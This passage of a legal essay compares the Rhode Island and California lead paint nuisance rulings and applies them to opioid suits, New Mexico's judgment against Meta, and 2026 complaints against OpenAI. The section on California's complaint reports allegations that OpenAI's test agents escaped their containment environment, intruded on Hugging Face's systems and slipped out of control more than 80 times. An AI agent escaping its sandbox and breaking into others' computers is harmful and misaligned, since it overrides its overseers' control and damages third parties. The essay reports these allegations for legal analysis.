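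The California judges said that Rhode Island's decision was easy to distinguish, partly because the justices there had looked only at the state's allegations and not at the evidence. This distinction is weak because the Rhode Island justices held that the claim failed even if every allegation was true, so better evidence about colouring books and window labels would not have helped.

The results differed because the two states' courts applied different law, mainly on control and public right. Affirmative promotion explains less of the difference, since Rhode Island had also accused the companies of promoting lead for use in homes and still lost. The California courts had decided that a company could be liable without controlling the paint, so they needed another way to keep public nuisance from covering every dangerous product. They did this by requiring that the company had promoted the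 product with actual knowledge of the hazard.

The two courts also interpreted legislative silence differently. In California, the companies pointed out that legislators had not passed a 2001 bill that would have declared certain lead hazards a nuisance. The California judges answered that unpassed bills are weak evidence of what a legislature intended, and that the state's laws did not make property owners solely responsible.

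The evidence did matter under California's rules. The California governments had advertisements from local newspapers and evidence about what each company knew, while much of Rhode Island's evidence concerned national campaigns and market shares. Rhode Island's jurors never had to decide whether each company actually knew of the danger, so their verdict alone would not have met California's standard.

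Whether a judge or a jury decided the case probably mattered least, since the governments won both trials. The judge's detailed written findings on knowledge and promotion may have helped California, because the appeals court could check them one by one. A jury's answers to three short questions give an appeals court much less to review.

### The opioid rulings

Suits over opioid painkillers were the next big test of public nuisance, and two state supreme courts rejected the claims. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It reasoned, much as Rhode Island's court had, that the company did not control its drugs after selling them and had not interfered with a public right. Oklahoma's statute defines a public nuisance in almost the same words as California's, so a broad statute does not guarantee California's result.

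The Ohio Supreme Court ruled on 10 December 2024 that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims arising from the sale of products. The ruling defeated the legal theory behind a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains, but the court relied on Ohio's statute and did not need to choose between Rhode Island's view of control and California's view of promotion.

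## Social media and AI companies, 2023 to 2026: how far the lead paint rulings apply

After the defeats in opioid cases, state governments went on to bring public nuisance claims against technology companies. Unlike pigment makers such as Sherwin-Williams, which could not change paint already on walls, many of these companies still run the product while it allegedly does harm. Meta, for example, can change Instagram at any time.

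### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023 over harm to children. Some of the state's lawyers came from Motley Rice, the successor to the firm that had helped Rhode Island sue the paint makers.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times by misleading young users about the risks. Penalties totaled $375 million, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

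Biedscheid found that Meta had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. One of the state's experts estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid thought their view of the evidence was too narrow.

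The estimate covers social media as a whole, and more American teenagers use YouTube or TikTok every day than Instagram. To link the harm to Meta specifically, Biedscheid relied heavily on weaker evidence from school staff, who said Instagram caused them the most trouble. The evidence of what Meta knew was stronger. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like".

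Meta's lawyers introduced the comparison to a polluting factory. They argued that a court can order such a factory to stop its emissions and cure the existing harm, but cannot close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted this argument and applied it to Meta in the ruling, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution.

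Biedscheid also accepted that many private injuries do not add up to a public nuisance. He found a public right because the harm spread beyond the platforms and burdened schools, hospitals and the police. This reasoning would probably not have persuaded the Rhode Island justices, who treated lead-poisoned children's injuries as private even though those children also need extra teaching and medical care. Meta would have had much more trouble with Rhode Island's control requirement, because it operates the platforms while the harm is happening.

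According to Legal Newsline, Meta had also argued that New Mexico's nuisance law does not cover legal products. Biedscheid concluded that the claim did not have to involve land or a public place, relying on a 1940 case in which the state's supreme court treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a public nuisance.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund. He cited California's lead paint ruling as precedent for the fund because he could not find a New Mexico case in which a court had created one. He also cited the ruling to show that a company remains liable even if others contributed to the nuisance. He did not mention the Rhode Island decision.

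Biedscheid followed the California ruling only in part. Each paint company had owed the whole sum, but he reduced Meta's payment to reflect other companies' share of the responsibility, even though Meta had not offered a way to divide it. California's fund could pay only for preventing future harm, while $420 million of New Mexico's is for treatment. Treating a teenager who is already depressed closely resembles compensating for past harm, although the money does not go to the teenager. Biedscheid tried to stay within the limits of abatement by cutting the state's proposed 15 years of spending to five and rejecting funding for new clinics. Meta has a reasonable argument on appeal that the award still exceeds those limits.

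The order also requires Meta to change its platforms in New Mexico. Users under 18 may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta must stop most push notifications to them at night and during school hours, hide "like counts" by default, and prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with them.

Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms. He thought the state's requests were vague and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He also left autoplay and infinite scroll alone, partly because Meta's competitors could have kept using them. A psychologist quoted in ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) was disappointed because she considers those features an important cause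 of problematic use.

Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico order, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). If it posts a bond, the five-year compliance period pauses until the appeal ends. Meta has also reached a large settlement with a group of states. Calvert (2026), who was still criticising the New Mexico ruling in October, contrasts it with that voluntary deal in *Lessons from New Mexico*. A settlement does not decide whether nuisance law applies to social media.

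### Two complaints against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The tenth count of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and causes addiction and cognitive decline, particularly in teenagers. It asks the court to declare the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT" in the state a public nuisance, and seeks abatement and money to cover the state's costs.

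Florida cites no lead paint case in its nuisance count, and parts of the count would be weak under either lead paint ruling. The count relies on wrongdoing alleged in the previous nine counts, which include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. That invites the Rhode Island objection that the state is using nuisance law to get around product liability law. Florida also alleges only that OpenAI "knew, or should have known" that ChatGPT would create a nuisance, while California required actual knowledge.

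Florida alleges early in its complaint that OpenAI and Altman operate and control ChatGPT, but in the product liability counts it calls the chatbot defective when it "leaves Defendants' control". Lawyers often plead inconsistent theories, but OpenAI could quote the second description in a state that requires control. The first description is more accurate because ChatGPT is a hosted model, meaning it runs on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI can change or withdraw it.

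California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to contain them and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

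Bonta alleges that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. He also alleges that other organisations suffered similar attacks and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He brings the nuisance claim under section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies abate public nuisances. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

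An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

Both complaints contain only allegations so far. Bonta filed his in San Francisco, where the trial court must follow published decisions of California's appeals courts, so the 2017 lead paint ruling will matter there whether or not his lawyers rely on it. Florida's courts can follow the California ruling, the Rhode Island ruling or neither.

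### Three situations under two tests

The table applies the two lead paint rulings to three kinds of AI harm. In the first, a company's own AI agents cause damage during testing, as California alleges. In the second, a hosted chatbot harms its users, as Florida alleges. In the third, someone misuses an open-weight model, whose files the maker has published so that anyone can run it. The table's answers are inferences from the rulings, not court holdings.

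| Issue | Agents in testing | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control when the damage occurs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public right | Uncertain; stronger if a shared service fails | Unlikely in Rhode Island, possible in California | Depends on what the misuse damages |
| Promotion with knowledge | Probably not needed | Possible, if the maker advertised safety and knew otherwise | Publishing the model is not enough |
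| Causation among several makers | Only one company involved | Chat records usually identify the maker | Modified copies may be untraceable |
| Abatement | Secure the tests or stop them | Change or withdraw the model | Pay for defences against misuse |

The testing case is the least like lead paint because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. It is closer to one of Rhode Island's earlier nuisance cases, in which a chemical dump exploded. OpenAI might argue that it could not have controlled agents that had escaped its supervision, but this defense should fail. The pigment makers lacked control because other people had bought the pigment, whereas nobody had taken over OpenAI's agents. Affirmative promotion hardly matters, because a company can be liable for damage caused by its own activity without having advertised anything.

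The difficulty is showing interference with a public right. Breaking into one company's computers is a private wrong, and a hundred break-ins might be a hundred private wrongs, like the injuries to the landowners along the polluted stream. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. Most of the internet consists of privately owned machines, although a court might compare it to a highway. The claim would be stronger if the agents had shut down something a whole community depended on, such as a water system.

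The July intrusion is also over, and a court cannot abate something that has already ended. California therefore needs to prove a continuing danger, which makes the allegation of 80 losses of control important. If California succeeds, the remedy is simpler than removing lead paint because OpenAI can contain and monitor its agents, or stop the tests, without access to anyone else's property.

A hosted chatbot also passes Rhode Island's control test. Users choose what to type, but the company decides how the model responds and can change it while people are using it, so the company could obey a court order to fix it. Rhode Island's justices would probably still reject the claim, because they would treat each user's injury as private. California's statute makes the number of victims relevant, but the state's judges also compared housing to water and sewers, and a chatbot is not yet a comparable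 necessity. Florida could try Biedscheid's argument about the burden on schools and hospitals.

Florida has some useful evidence of promotion in OpenAI's assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which resembles the paint companies' advice to use lead paint indoors. Under California's test, the state would have to prove that OpenAI actually knew when it gave that assurance that teenagers' use of ChatGPT was hazardous. Causation is easier to prove for an individual user than it was with paint, since chat records can show what the chatbot wrote. Proving that ChatGPT has caused cognitive decline across a state would be much harder.

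Open-weight models are the most like sold pigment, because the publisher cannot change or recall the files once other people have copied them. Developers can modify a model or build it into their own products, much as paint makers mixed other companies' pigment into their paint. After an attack, nobody may be able to tell whose model the attacker used. In Rhode Island the claim would fail for lack of control, however good the evidence. In California lack of control would not matter. Under the substantial factor test, it might not matter whose model people chose either, if a company's promotion led them to use open-weight models in a way it knew was hazardous.

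Publishers of open-weight models differ from the lead paint companies in what they promote. The paint companies recommended the use that poisoned children, whereas a criminal who uses an open-weight model for fraud is usually doing something the publisher never recommended and may have prohibited. Publishing the model is therefore closer to selling lead paint, which was not enough for liability in California. A company would face a greater risk of liability if it advertised a model's lack of safeguards to people it knew wanted to commit fraud.

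Abatement would also be harder than with paint. Inspectors can find lead paint in a house and remove it, but there is no list of everyone who has copied a model. An abatement fund could help hospitals or banks defend themselves, but it could not remove the hazard.

Under the control requirement, a company that keeps its AI model on its own computers and can fix it might be liable, while one that publishes the same model and gives up that ability would escape liability. A court that wanted to avoid this awkward result could instead follow section 834 of the Restatement, which does not require continuing control.

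### Negligence, product liability and the role of courts

A person harmed by a hosted chatbot usually knows which company runs it, so ordinary claims are much more practical than they were for lead paint. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded one plaintiff $6 million, as ABC News reported.

Florida has also pleaded negligence and product liability. Its design claim depends on whether OpenAI could feasibly have built a safer chatbot, which is a more precise question than whether ChatGPT unreasonably interferes with public rights. These claims seem better suited than nuisance to compensating injured users.

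Under nuisance law, a court can order changes for a whole state before more people are hurt. This advantage is not unique to nuisance, since Florida is also seeking injunctions under its consumer protection law. Nuisance may be most useful in the testing case, even though that case least resembles lead paint. Product liability fits badly when a company has not sold the product, and negligence suits mostly compensate people after the damage.

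Thomas Merrill objects to modern nuisance suits more generally, arguing that they let judges and government lawyers make policy that legislatures should make, under a standard too vague for companies to know what the law requires. Leslie Kendrick takes worries about the role of courts seriously, but thinks public nuisance can be a legitimate response when other parts of government have failed to deal with a problem.

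The New Mexico ruling partly supports both of them. Biedscheid set the limit of 90 hours a month without explaining the number, which looks more like legislation than judging. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline. But he also adopted many of Meta's proposals and refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would do.

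Merrill's argument is stronger for features that the whole industry uses. Biedscheid himself wrote that infinite scroll and reliable age checks for younger teenagers were matters for the other branches of government, because he had authority over only one company. That limit matters less for AI testing, because a court can order one lab to contain its agents, and the order will reduce the danger from that lab even if its competitors do nothing.

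### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. New Mexico had planned for this defence, and its Department of Justice says it deliberately targeted the design of Meta's products rather than suing Meta as a publisher. Biedscheid agreed that Section 230 did not block such a claim.

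OpenAI would probably find the Section 230 defence harder to use, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. One of the decisions Biedscheid relied on found that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. But the same reasoning could help OpenAI, since the First Amendment may protect a company's own expression.

Calvert warns that nuisance suits are dangerous for businesses built on speech, because judges can force them to redesign their services. The lead paint companies' free speech defence concerned only their advertising, whereas a chatbot's product is itself speech. An order restricting what ChatGPT may tell adults would raise a much harder constitutional question than an order to hide the number of likes from teenagers.

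Biedscheid restricted Meta's chatbots without discussing the First Amendment in that part of the ruling. The restriction covers only sexualised or romantic exchanges that involve minors, so it offers little guidance on a broader order. His comments on misuse may matter more to AI companies. When Meta expressed surprise that people were not using its chatbots as intended, he answered that a company should expect teenagers and others to use them maliciously or mischievously.

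Neither defence would help OpenAI much in the California case, at least for the intrusions themselves. Breaking into another company's computers is not speech, and the agents' actions were not content posted by a user.
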